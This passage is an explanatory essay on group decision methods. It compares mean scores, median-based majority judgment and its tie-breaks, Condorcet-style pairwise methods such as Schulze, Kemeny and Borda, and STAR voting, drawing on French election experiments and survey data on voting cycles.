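Experiments at French presidential elections show that voters use a scale of −1 to 1 differently from a scale of 0 to 2. The choice between them can therefore affect the mean order, even though adding 1 to every score on the first scale would leave that order unchanged.

During the 2012 French presidential election, researchers invited people at five polling stations to score the ten candidates after casting their official votes, and 2,340 agreed. Participants in Saint-Étienne used a scale of 0 to 2, those in Louvigny −1 to 1 and those in Strasbourg 0 to 20. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018) weighted the ballots to match the national result and added a point to the Louvigny scores to make them comparable with the 0 to 2 scores. The average score was 0.56 on the 0 to 2 scale and 0.82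 on the adjusted −1 to 1 scale. François Hollande came first on both, but Marine Le Pen was fifth on the first and eighth on the second. Her average was almost the same on both, at 0.67 and 0.66, but three minor candidates who ranked below her on the first scale had higher averages than her on the second.

Part of this came from the researchers counting blanks as 0, which is the worst score on one scale but the middle score on the one used in Louvigny. Obscure candidates therefore gained automatically there. Blanks cannot explain why the share of voters giving the Green candidate, Eva Joly, the highest score rose from 8% to 20%. The comparison also relied on different towns and on heavy weighting, which counted each Le Pen voter in Louvigny 3.6 times.

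Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon fixed both problems in their 2017 experiment. They handed out different scales at random within the same polling stations and told voters that a blank counted as the lowest score. The table gives some of the mean scores from Strasbourg, where about 250 people used each scale.

| Candidate | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1, with a point added |
|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
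| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

All six minor candidates, including Nicolas Dupont-Aignan and Jacques Cheminade, did significantly better on the scale with a negative score. The changes for Emmanuel Macron and Le Pen were too small to rule out chance. Voters who did not support an obscure candidate were often reluctant to give a −1 and chose 0 instead, but people who rejected Le Pen gave her the lowest score whatever its number. First place moved from Jean-Luc Mélenchon to Benoît Hamon. That change may be due to chance because there were so few voters, and Mélenchon led on both four-point scales in the same experiment.

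For a group that wants a dependable order, the number of points on the scale seems to matter less than starting it at 0. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, where voters used either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5, the major candidates received about the same share of the maximum on both scales. Two little-known candidates gained slightly on the longer one, one of them rising from 6% of the maximum to 9%. In 2012, the 0 to 20 scale produced much the same spread of scores as the 0 to 2 scale once the researchers had grouped its scores into three bands, though three pairs of candidates next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

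The length of the scale had a much clearer effect on voters' influence. In Hérouville, 84% of voters used the full range of the 0 to 3 scale, but only 65% did so on the 0 to 5 scale. Almost everyone gave somebody the lowest score, so the voters who didn't use the full range were withholding the highest. A voter whose scores run from 0 to 3 on the 0 to 5 scale has 60% of the possible effect on the gap between their favourite and least favourite candidates. Baujard and colleagues consider such unequal influence undesirable in a democracy, and rescaling would remove it. But they also quote Sylvain Spinelli, president of a French association that campaigns for scoring from −2 to 2, who says voters who use only part of the scale are "abstaining just a bit" and leaving the decision to others. Rescaling would give those voters influence they had chosen not to use.

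## Ranking by median score

In the five-person example above, one member's 5 for A outweighed four members' 1s for B and C. Ranking by median reverses that result, because A's scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a median of 0, while B and C have medians of 1. Even if A's one supporter could give it 1,000, its median would still be 0 and it would still rank last.

With nine members, the median is the fifth of each option's sorted scores.

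| Option | Scores, highest to lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

B, which tied for last by mean, comes first, and A and C tie for second. The four members who gave B a 0 could have given it a 1 or a 2 without changing its median. But B has no scores between 0 and 2, so a 0 from one of its five supporters would have lowered its median to 0 and put it last.

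### Even numbers of scores

When the number of scores is even, there are two middle scores. The scientist Francis Galton, who recommended the median for collective estimates in 1907, averaged them. Balinski and Laraki take the lower one, partly because averaging "good" and "excellent" would require turning them into numbers first.

Their other reason for using the lower middle score is that it favours agreement. Suppose four members give X scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and all give Y a 1. Averaging the middle scores produces a tie at 1, and taking the upper one puts X ahead by 2 to 1. Taking the lower one puts Y ahead by 1 to 0. This lower median is the highest score that more than half the members gave or exceeded. X's is 0 because only half the members scored it any higher.

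### Breaking ties with majority judgment

Medians often tie. A scale of 0 to 2 has only three possible medians, so among any four options at least two must tie. Longer scales help less than their length suggests, because people don't use the whole scale. When Balinski and Laraki tried five verbal grades at a Bordeaux wine competition in 2006, 97% of the judges' grades fell into three of the five.

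Majority judgment orders options by the lower median. It breaks ties by removing one median score from each tied option and comparing the medians of the remaining scores, repeating this until the medians differ. For A and C, that takes four removals.

| Scores removed from each | A's remaining scores | C's remaining scores | Medians of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
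| 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |

C therefore ranks above A, and the full order is B, C, A. A comes last even though it has the highest mean. Two options stay tied under majority judgment only if they have the same set of scores.

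Using the lower middle score rather than the upper one can change a result in practice. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) describes a jury of six at Université Paris-Dauphine that graded students applying for doctoral fellowships. Student X received one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Student Y received two Excellents, two Very Goods, one Good and one Passable. Both medians are Very Good. Removing two median grades from each leaves X with Excellent, Very Good, Very Good and Good, and Y with Excellent, Excellent, Good and Passable. The lower middle grade is now Very Good for X and Good for Y, so X ranks higher. If the jury had used the upper middle grade throughout, Y would have ranked higher, with Excellent against X's Very Good.

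Large groups can use a shortcut to order two tied options. For each option, let *p* be the share of members who score it above its median and *q* the share who score it below. If the largest of the four shares is a *p*, that option goes ahead, and if it is a *q*, that option goes behind. A has *p* = 2/9 and *q* = 0, and C has *p* = 3/9 and *q* = 2/9. The largest share is C's *p* of 3/9, so C goes ahead, as before. If the largest share is itself tied, the group has to go back to removing scores one at a time.

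### Fabre's alternatives

Once the shortcut has found the largest of the four shares, it ignores the other three. Two members scored C below its median and nobody scored A below its median, but this doesn't help A. *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (Fabre, 2020) sets out three rules that use the shares of members both above and below the median. The rules work out as follows, where *m* is the share of members who give exactly the median score (7/9 for A and 4/9 for C).

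| Rule | Formula | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judgment | *p* − *q* | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Central judgment | (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*) | 1 | 1/5 |
| Usual judgment | (*p* − *q*) / *m* | 2/7 | 1/4 |

All three put A above C, so the order becomes B, A, C. The usual judgment puts A ahead only narrowly. It gives the same order you would get by spreading the members who gave a 1 evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and finding the point with half the members on either side. That point is about 1.14 for A and 1.13 for C.

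The choice among these rules also matters in large electorates. Balinski and Laraki's 2017 paper includes a poll from the 2012 French presidential election, in which 737 people graded ten candidates on seven levels from Outstanding to To Reject. The top two, François Hollande and François Bayrou, had the same median grade, and five candidates further down all had a median of Poor. All four rules put Hollande first. The table shows how they rank the five candidates with a median of Poor.

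| Candidate | Above Poor | Below Poor | Majority judgment | Typical and central | Usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont-Aignan | 40.6% | 33.9% | 5th | 5th | 5th |
| Joly | 36.8% | 38.5% | 6th | 7th | 6th |
| Poutou | 26.2% | 45.7% | 7th | 8th | 8th |
| Le Pen | 46.1% | 47.6% | 8th | 6th | 7th |
| Arthaud | 24.8% | 49.9% | 9th | 9th | 9th |

Only Marine Le Pen moves relative to the others. She had many supporters and slightly more opponents, and under majority judgment only the opponents determined her place. If 12 of the 737 people had raised her from Poor to Fair, her supporters would have outnumbered her opponents by one and she would have jumped from eighth to fifth. Under Fabre's rules, the same 12 people would have moved her up by one place at most. This is what Fabre means by saying that majority judgment lacks continuity and the usual judgment has it. Fabre's software can apply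 the rules to this poll, which its manual, *Implementation of Voting Rules Electing the Candidate with Highest Median Grade* (2020), uses as the example.

Balinski and Laraki defend their tie-break with a theorem about polarized pairs. Two options are polarized if no member scores both of them higher than some other member does. For such pairs, they argue, no compromise is possible and the majority should decide. They prove that among methods that use grades and meet conditions much like Arrow's, only majority judgment always agrees with the majority on polarized pairs, ties aside. A and C are a polarized pair. Three members prefer C and two prefer A, so majority judgment agrees with the majority here and Fabre's rules don't. Fabre answers such claims by calling the properties peculiar to majority judgment "idiosyncratic features" that few people would demand of a voting rule.

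Laraki (2022), in *Pourquoi le jugement majoritaire*, adds that the typical judgment is easier to exploit by exaggerating and is kinder to middle-of-the-road candidates. One of Laraki's examples has these grades:

| Candidate | Excellent | Passable | To Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48% | 5% | 47% |
| Y | 47% | 48% | 5% |

Majority judgment elects X, because 48% is the largest share above or below the median. Fabre's three rules all elect Y, and on these figures most people would probably agree with Fabre. But Laraki argues that the 47% who reject X may think X passable and be exaggerating to help Y. The better rule therefore depends on whether a group believes its members' low scores are sincere.

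### Grades without equal steps

The median's main advantage is that it depends only on the order of the grades. Counting "excellent" as 4 instead of 2 changed the ranking by mean, but it doesn't change the ranking by median. B's median becomes 4, and A's and C's stay at 1. All the tie-breaks described above also give the same results, because they use only the order of the scores or the number of members above and below the median. Balinski and Laraki doubt that the steps on most scales are equal. They note that on a diving judge's scale, going from 9 to 9½ is much harder than going from 4½ to 5.

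The median does require members to mean the same thing by each grade. Rescaling each member's scores, as in the last section, shows how much the ranking depends on this. All three medians become 2, with two members scoring C below the median, three scoring A below it and four scoring B below it. Majority judgment, the typical judgment and the usual judgment all rank the options C, A, B, so B falls from first to last. The central judgment leaves the three options tied, because nobody scores any of them above the median.

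The order also depends on which grades the group uses. If it had used only two, "unacceptable" for a 0 and "acceptable" for a 1 or a 2, all nine members would have accepted A, seven would have accepted C and five would have accepted B. Majority judgment would then have given A, C, B, the reverse of its order on the three-point scale. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method meeting their conditions can always avoid such changes when a group merges neighbouring grades. They recommend five to seven grades for elections.

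Balinski and Laraki put a precise question on the ballot, asking what kind of president each candidate would be, to help voters grade by the same standard. Their evidence that this works is an experiment in Orsay, near Paris, at the 2007 presidential election. Voters in three precincts graded twelve candidates, and the average ballot contained 0.7 Excellents in every precinct, between 1.2 and 1.4 Very Goods, and between 4.3 and 4.7 of the lowest grade. This shows that the precincts used the grades alike, but harsh and generous voters within each precinct could still have offset each other. Balinski and Laraki also argue that two Excellents have more in common than two first places on ranked ballots, since a voter can rank a mediocre candidate first. This is a fair point, but majority comparisons don't require two voters' first places to mean the same thing.

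The median also resists extreme scores. Galton argued for it on the grounds that a majority would reject any higher value as too high and any lower one as too low. A member whose honest score for an option is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. If members want the final grade for a single option to be as close as possible to their own opinion, no other score serves them better than an honest one. Laslier (2018), in *The strange “Majority Judgment”*, accepts this but points out that members can gain by exaggerating when they are choosing between options.

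The drawback of this resistance is that a voter's preference between two candidates may not affect their order. If both candidates have a median of Fair, a voter who grades one Excellent and the other Good does nothing to separate them, because both grades are above Fair. Laslier reports that this surprises people who try the method, since they assume the better grade must help their favourite.

### A hundred voters against one

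Laslier's best-known example has 101 voters, who score X and Y out of 20.

| Voters | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

X's median is 9 and Y's is 10, so Y wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer X. If each option's scores are sorted from highest to lowest, X has the higher score in every position except the 51st, which alone determines the median.

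Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, calls the example extremely improbable. The last voter alone could set X's median anywhere from 9 to 20 and Y's anywhere from 0 to 11, and he says nothing like this has ever happened in practice. Balinski also uses the example to criticise approval voting, which Laslier favours. If voters approve of every candidate they score at 10 or more, Y also wins under approval voting, by 51 approvals to 50.

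The first reply is convincing for a large electorate with a range of opinions, but much less so for a small group. B's scores in the nine-member example have the same kind of gap, with five 2s, four 0s and nothing in between, so any one of B's five supporters can lower its median from 2 to 0, the full length of the scale. French critics have continued to object to majority judgment since a citizens' primary adopted it in 2021. La Grande Conversation's *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ? (I)* (2023) repeats the 101-voter example with verbal grades, and Renard's *Jugement majoritaire (II)* (2023) argues against using the median to choose between candidates.

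In a 2017 paper, Balinski and Laraki reply more broadly that the majority's choice between two options isn't always the right one. Ten voters and a scale of 0 to 2 are enough to show this. Three voters give X a 2 and Y a 1, three give X a 1 and Y a 0, and four give X a 0 and Y a 2. X wins the majority comparison by six to four. But Y has four 2s, three 1s and three 0s, while X has three 2s, three 1s and four 0s, so Y's scores are better overall. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox. Majority judgment and the mean both avoid it by choosing Y.

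This is a good reason not to treat majority comparisons as infallible, but it doesn't justify the median's result in Laslier's example. Here, six voters prefer X by one point each, and four prefer Y by two. In Laslier's example, 100 voters prefer X by nine points each and one prefers Y by one point, so X should win whether the group cares about the number of voters or the strength of their preferences.

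### Two late diners

In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends grade two restaurants.

| Restaurant | Excellent | Very good | Good | Quite good | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Nine friends grade restaurants X and Y. X's median is Quite good and Y's is Acceptable, so they choose X. Then two more friends arrive, and both grade X Excellent and Y Very good. The median is now the sixth of eleven grades. X's median is still Quite good, but Y's rises from Acceptable to Good because Y has no grades in between, so the group switches to Y. If the two latecomers had not voted, the group would have kept X, which they both preferred.

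Because the median order lacks separability, as noted earlier, the result could also depend on two latecomers with no preference between the restaurants. If they had graded both restaurants Excellent, the group would have chosen Y, and if they had graded both Acceptable, it would have chosen X.

Balinski replies that the reversal needs a gap at a specific place in Y's grades, and that no candidate has had such a gap in any experiment with a hundred or more voters. The latecomers also saw little difference between the restaurants. If they had graded X Good or better and Y Acceptable or worse, X would have stayed ahead. Balinski and Laraki add that every method that always elects the Condorcet winner can also give people a worse result because they voted, so the objection applies to majority comparisons as well as to the median.

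Balinski rejects separability outright, arguing that someone who finds both options excellent has said something different from someone who finds both inadequate, and that the count should reflect the difference. This makes sense for grading each option, but it is harder to accept for deciding which option the group prefers. Suppose a tenth member joins the nine and gives A, B and C a 0 each. B now has five 2s and five 0s, so its lower median is 0, and it drops from first to last because of someone who has no preference among the three. If the newcomer had given all three a 2, B would have stayed first.

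### The missing half

Laslier also has an example about ordinary politics. Imagine voters spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, each of whom gives candidates higher scores the closer they are. If the spread is perfectly even, the Condorcet winner is at 0.5, with half the voters on each side. Now let the electorate lean slightly to the right, with 49% of voters spread evenly over the left half and 51% over the right half. The Condorcet winner is still the point with half the voters on each side, which has moved only to

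*c* = 0.5 + 1/102 ≈ 0.51

The candidate with the best median is somewhere else entirely. A high median requires half the voters to be close to the candidate, and it doesn't matter how far away the others are. The half that fits into the shortest stretch of the line is the one from *c* to 1, and the best position for serving it is the middle of that stretch:

*j* = (*c* + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.75

Laslier concludes that choosing the option with the highest median score means picking the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy, making its least satisfied member as happy as possible, and neglecting everyone else.

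Balinski answers that the median is both the lowest score in the upper half and the highest score in the lower half, so by Laslier's reasoning the method would neglect everybody. Any voter who arrives, leaves or changes a grade may change the median. Balinski also considers the line a crude model of politics and sees a benefit in the result. With an evenly spread electorate, a candidate anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 can compete under majority judgment, whereas the mean and majority comparisons draw all candidates to the centre.

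In the electorate that leans right, the median distance between voters and the candidate is about 0.250 for the candidate at 0.51 and 0.245 for the one at 0.75. The average distance is about 0.25 for the first and 0.31 for the second. Ranking by median score therefore favors the candidate at 0.75 because of a tiny gain in median distance, despite a substantial loss to the voters on the left. Such a small gain would decide the result only on a very fine scale. With seven grades, the two candidates would have the same median and a tie-break would decide between them, unless the boundary between two grades happened to fall between those median distances.

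## Ranking by majority comparisons

Majority comparisons use only which of two options each member scores higher, not the mean or median score. In the nine-member example, everyone in a bloc agrees, so each bloc's preference between two options fits in one table cell.

| Comparison | 2 members (2, 2, 0) | 3 members (1, 2, 2) | 4 members (1, 0, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Equal | B | A | A wins 4–3 |
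| A and C | A | C | Equal | C wins 3–2 |
| B and C | B | Equal | C | C wins 4–2 |

C beats both A and B, and A beats B, so the majority order is C, A, B. This puts the winner by mean, A, in second place and the winner by median, B, in last.

A group with *c* options makes *c*(*c* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten options. If no comparison ends in a tie, a majority order exists exactly when every option has a different number of wins. Here C has two wins, A has one and B has none, so the order is C, A, B.

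### What the comparisons ignore

Rescaling a member's scores cannot change the majority order, because it doesn't change how that member ranks the options. Adding an option doesn't change the counts between existing options either, but when the options were ranked by rescaled means, adding option D moved A from second place to first.

Rescaling the nine members' scores also gave C, A, B by mean and by majority judgment. This agreement is to be expected, because each member used only two different scores, so rescaling turns every ballot into a list of approved and unapproved options. Brams and Potthoff prove that with two grades, the mean, the median, the Borda count and majority comparisons all choose the same winner. If every score is 0 or 1, X's lead over Y in total points is the number of members who approve X but not Y, minus the number who approve Y but not X. That is also X's margin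 in the majority comparison, so the mean and majority comparisons must give the same order, and no cycle can occur.

With three or more grades, majority comparisons can produce a different order from the mean, because a comparison counts a one-point preference the same as a ten-point preference. Suppose five members give X a 6 and Y a 5, and the other four give X a 0 and Y a 10. X wins by five to four, though its mean is 3.3 and Y's is 7.2. If the scores are honest and comparable, that is a poor result. But a group that doubts whether its members use the scale in the same way may accept the risk, since nobody can gain influence over a comparison by using bigger numbers.

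### A cycle among nine members

Brams and Potthoff also give an example in which nine members' scores produce no majority order.

| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 5–4 and C beats A by 7–2. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so whichever option the group ranks first, a majority prefers another.

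*Ranked pairs* goes through the wins from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. Here the method keeps C's 7–2 win over A, then A's 6–3 win over B. Together these put C above B, so the method discards B's 5–4 win over C. The order is C, A, B.

The *Schulze method*, which Markus Schulze introduced in 1997, also uses indirect wins. A chain of comparisons from one option to another is as strong as its weakest link, and a link's strength is the number of members on its winning side. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2009) explains that these chain comparisons can never form a cycle.

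| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | C to A: 7 | A to B to C: 5 |
| C and B | C to A to B: 6 | B to C: 5 |
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 |

C loses directly to B, but the chain through A more than makes up for it. The order is again C, A, B.

*Kemeny's method* chooses, from all possible orders, the one that agrees with the most individual preferences. The order C, A, B agrees with seven members about C and A, six about A and B, and four about C and B, for a total of 17.

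| Order | Preferences it agrees with, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 17 |
| B, C, A | 15 |
| C, B, A | 14 |
| A, B, C | 13 |
| A, C, B | 12 |
| B, A, C | 10 |

Three options have only six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so a larger list needs a computer.

The group could also fall back on the mean, which puts C first with 11 points. A and B tie with 8 each, and A's 6–3 win over B can settle the tie. This agreement with the other methods depends on the scores. If the group had used a scale of 0 to 10 and the two members who favour A had given it a 10, every comparison would have come out the same, but A would have led with 24 points to C's 11 and B's 8.

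The first three methods agree here because, with only three options, each in effect discards the weakest win, which is B's over C. But a majority of five of the nine members still prefers B to C, and B would beat C if A were removed. Any way of breaking this cycle lets the presence of one option affect the order of the other two, which majority comparisons otherwise avoid.

A group that uses ranked pairs or the Schulze method must also decide how to measure the strength of a win when some members score both options equally. A 5–4 win is stronger than a 4–1 win with four members indifferent if the group counts winning votes, but weaker if it uses the margin. Camps and colleagues count each tie as half a vote for each side, which turns the 4–1 win into 6–3 and makes it the stronger of the two, as it is by margin.

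The choice may matter in real elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined 16 elections without a Condorcet winner, two in the United States and 14 in Scotland. Ranked pairs, Schulze and minimax (which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest) chose the same winner in each, apart from complications with ties. In one, a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Discarding the smallest margin would put Arab first, but Todd and Volić report Worlobah as the winner under all three methods. Counting winning votes instead of margins could explain the difference, since not every voter ranked every candidate.

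In a longer list, a cycle may involve only some of the options. Camps and colleagues build their method around the principle that if more than half the voters prefer each option in one set to each option outside it, every option in the set should rank above all the others. A group that uses the mean to break a cycle should therefore apply it only to the options in the cycle. Otherwise, an option that loses to all of them might end up ahead.

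### The Borda count as a sum of margins

The Borda count uses the same pairwise table, but adds up the results instead of asking only who won. On a single ballot, an option earns one point for each option ranked below it and half a point for each option tied with it. Over the whole group, X's points from its comparison with Y are therefore the number of members who prefer X plus half the number who are indifferent. With *n* members, that equals *n*/2 plus half of X's margin over Y, where a defeat counts as a negative margin. Adding up all the comparisons gives

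Borda points of X = *n*(*c* − 1)/2 + ½ × (sum of X's margins)

For nine members and three options, the first term is 9.

| Option | Margins | Sum | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 over B, −1 against C | 0 | 9 |
| B | −1 against A, −2 against C | −3 | 7.5 |
| C | +1 over A, +2 over B | +3 | 10.5 |

The Borda order is C, A, B, the same as the majority order. Counting the ballots directly gives the same totals. Each member ties two options for first, which earn 1.5 points each, and the third earns none. Six members have A in their top pair, five have B and seven have C.

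The formula also shows how far the Borda count can depart from majority comparisons. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so it gets more than the average number of points and cannot come last. But another option can overtake it by winning one comparison by a large margin. In an example from Barbaro and Kurella, 60% of voters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. A beats both rivals by 20 percentage points. B loses to A by 20 points but beats C by 100. B's margins add up to 80 and A's to 40, so B wins the Borda count, although A would win if C dropped out.

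### STAR voting

STAR voting ("score then automatic runoff") combines total scores with one majority comparison. The two candidates with the highest totals go to a runoff, which uses the same ballots. The finalist whom more voters scored above the other wins. According to Ballotpedia's *STAR voting*, the Equal Vote Coalition, an American campaign group, developed the method in 2014.

In the nine-member example, A reaches the final with 11 points, but B and C tie for the other place with 10. Under STAR Voting Action's *STAR Voting Technical Specifications* (2024), the tied option that more voters prefer goes through. C therefore reaches the final and beats A 3–2. If a coin toss had sent B through, A would have won 4–3. The tie-break also decides the winner in the cycle. C leads with 11 points, and A and B tie for the other place. A goes through because more voters prefer it to B. C then beats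 A 7–2, but it would have lost to B 5–4.

The runoff prevents one strong preference from outweighing several weak ones. In the earlier five-person example, A has the highest total because of one member's 5, but it loses the runoff four to one, whether it faces B or C. Under STAR, however, an option that would beat each of the others head-to-head can still miss the runoff. Suppose three voters give X, Y and Z scores of 4, 4 and 5, and two give them 5, 4 and 0. Z beats both rivals 3–2, but the totals are 22, 20 and 15, so X and Y reach the runoff and X wins.

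To get a full ranking, a group can remove the winner and repeat both rounds with the remaining options, as the specifications prescribe for elections with several seats. In the nine-member example, this gives the order C, A, B.

Most of STAR's history in public elections is in Oregon, where voters have rejected it three times.

| Place | Year | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane County | 2018 | 75,807 (48%) | 83,450 (52%) |
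| Eugene | 2024 | 15,871 (36%) | 28,818 (64%) |
| Oakridge | 2024 | 653 (46%) | 753 (54%) |

Eugene would have used STAR voting from 2026 to elect its mayor, its council and the board of its water and electric utility. OPB's *Eugene rejects STAR voting rating based system* (2024) reports that supporters hoped it would end worries about spoiler candidates, while several voter advocacy groups objected that it had not been tested enough. Ballotpedia's *Oregon 2024 local ballot measures* describes Oakridge's proposal as a trial over three elections, in 2026, 2028 and 2030. A statewide initiative did not reach the 2024 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon STAR Voting Initiative (2024)*.

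Parties and private organisations have been more willing to try STAR. The Independent Party of Oregon used it for its 2020 primary, as IVN's *New bill introduced in Oregon would make history with STAR Voting* reports. STAR Voting's *Case Studies*, on the campaign's own website, lists a musicians' union, the Democratic Party of Oregon's elections of presidential delegates, and the first election of a public official by the method, in Astoria, Oregon. In late 2026 STAR Voting also listed campaigns in British Columbia and Los Angeles.

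### Cycles in 253 national elections

Cycles are easy to construct, but Barbaro and Kurella found almost none in national electorates. They used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a collection of surveys conducted after national elections. Their data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents. Each respondent rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like.

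Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with unrated options last, and compared every pair of parties or candidates. They treated equal ratings as indifference and left respondents who rated both options equally out of that pair's comparison. They also dropped elections in which the survey asked about only two candidates, which removed several American presidential elections.

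A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. Cycles were also very rare further down the order. Only five of about 8,100 sets of three options formed a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella checked whether the results depended on who happened to be in each survey. For every election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no sample produced a cycle. Peru's presidential election produced one in about 26% of samples, the parliamentary election held at the same time in about 18%, and Iceland's 2003 election in about 11%.

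The Peruvian cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted survey respondents to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. None of the 10,000 weighted samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. Weights were available for only some elections. In one of these, Croatia in 2007, weighting raised the share of samples with cycles to 11.4%.

To allow for imprecise ratings, Barbaro and Kurella also added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating and recalculated the result, again 10,000 times per election. This breaks nearly all ties and reverses a one-point preference about 15% of the time. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of these trials. In Iceland, the share of trials with cycles fell to about 2%, which suggests that many of the cycles there came from respondents who rated parties equally. Replacing blanks with the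 other respondents' median rating sometimes changed the Condorcet winner but did not meaningfully change the number of cycles.

The published figures are not entirely consistent. The article singles out only Peru and Iceland among the parliamentary elections, but its supplement, *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025), also lists cycles in 8.2% of samples for Hong Kong in 2012 and 7.8% for Latvia in 2018. Barbaro and Kurella also review earlier research, which found a likely cycle in only two national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

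Close results did not make cycles likely. In the 2017 Dutch survey of 938 people, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only the 50 people who ranked the parties GreenLeft, VVD, D66 preferred the loser in both comparisons. Many others preferred the loser in one and the winner in the other, so they helped with one reversal but hindered the other. Only one of the 10,000 samples produced a cycle.

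Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale, and they seldom ranked the middle party last. D66 therefore beat every rival in the survey's majority comparisons, although it won only 12% of the vote. The candidate with the most votes can lose every comparison, as Vicente Fox did in the survey on Mexico's 2000 presidential election. The Borda count came much closer to majority comparisons, and 93.4% of its winners were also Condorcet winners.

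### Why a small committee may be different

A committee choosing between a new roof, a youth programme and a website may have nothing like a left–right scale, so there may be no middle option that few members rank last. Its small size also makes the result more sensitive to individual members. A few unusual respondents hardly affect a margin in a large survey, but in the nine-member example C beats A by only three members to two.

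Data on smaller groups are less reassuring than the national surveys. Todd and Volić analysed 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can run a ranked vote. Only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner, compared with 99.6% of 538 ranked elections in the United States, most of them for public office. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. A tied comparison, like a cycle, can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are much more common when few people vote, so the remaining 26.4% does not measure how often cycles occur.

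Ties can prevent a consistent order even without a cycle. In another of Brams and Potthoff's examples, three voters give A, B and C scores of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). B beats C 2–1, but A ties with each of them 1–1. A cannot share a place with both B and C if B ranks above C. B has the highest mean, with 3 points in total, while A and C tie with 2 each, so a group that had agreed to fall back on the mean would still need another tie-break.

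Some of the more complicated patterns of wins and losses cannot occur with few voters, though three voters are enough for a simple cycle. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), a paper on small deliberative bodies, notes that any pattern can occur with enough voters, even if every voter has a strict ranking. The classic construction uses *c*(*c* − 1) voters for *c* options, or 90 for ten options. Fewer will do, but the number needed still grows with the number of options.

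## Why the three methods disagree, and how often

All three methods start from the same table of scores. Take two options, X and Y, and let *d*ᵢ be member *i*'s score for X minus the same member's score for Y. As the section on means showed, the gap between the two means is the average of these differences:

mean(X) − mean(Y) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The majority comparison uses only the sign of each difference, so X wins if more differences are positive than negative. With an odd number of members and no equal scores, this happens exactly when the median difference is above zero, whereas the mean order ranks X higher when the mean difference is above zero. The two methods conflict when a few large differences in one direction add up to more than many small ones in the other.

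The median order sorts X's scores and Y's scores separately and compares the two middle ones, which may come from different members. It doesn't use the difference between each member's two scores. Suppose three members score X and Y at (4, 5), (6, 7) and (9, 0). X's median is 6, from the second member, and Y's is 5, from the first. Both of those members prefer Y, yet X has the higher median. The median of the differences (X minus Y) is −1, while the difference between the medians is +1.

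In the nine-member example, there is no pair on which all three calculations agree.

| Pair | Total of the differences | Majority comparison | Medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead by 1 | A wins 4–3 | 1 and 2 |
| A and C | A ahead by 1 | C wins 3–2 | 1 and 1 |
| B and C | Level | C wins 4–2 | 2 and 1 |

### One method against the other two

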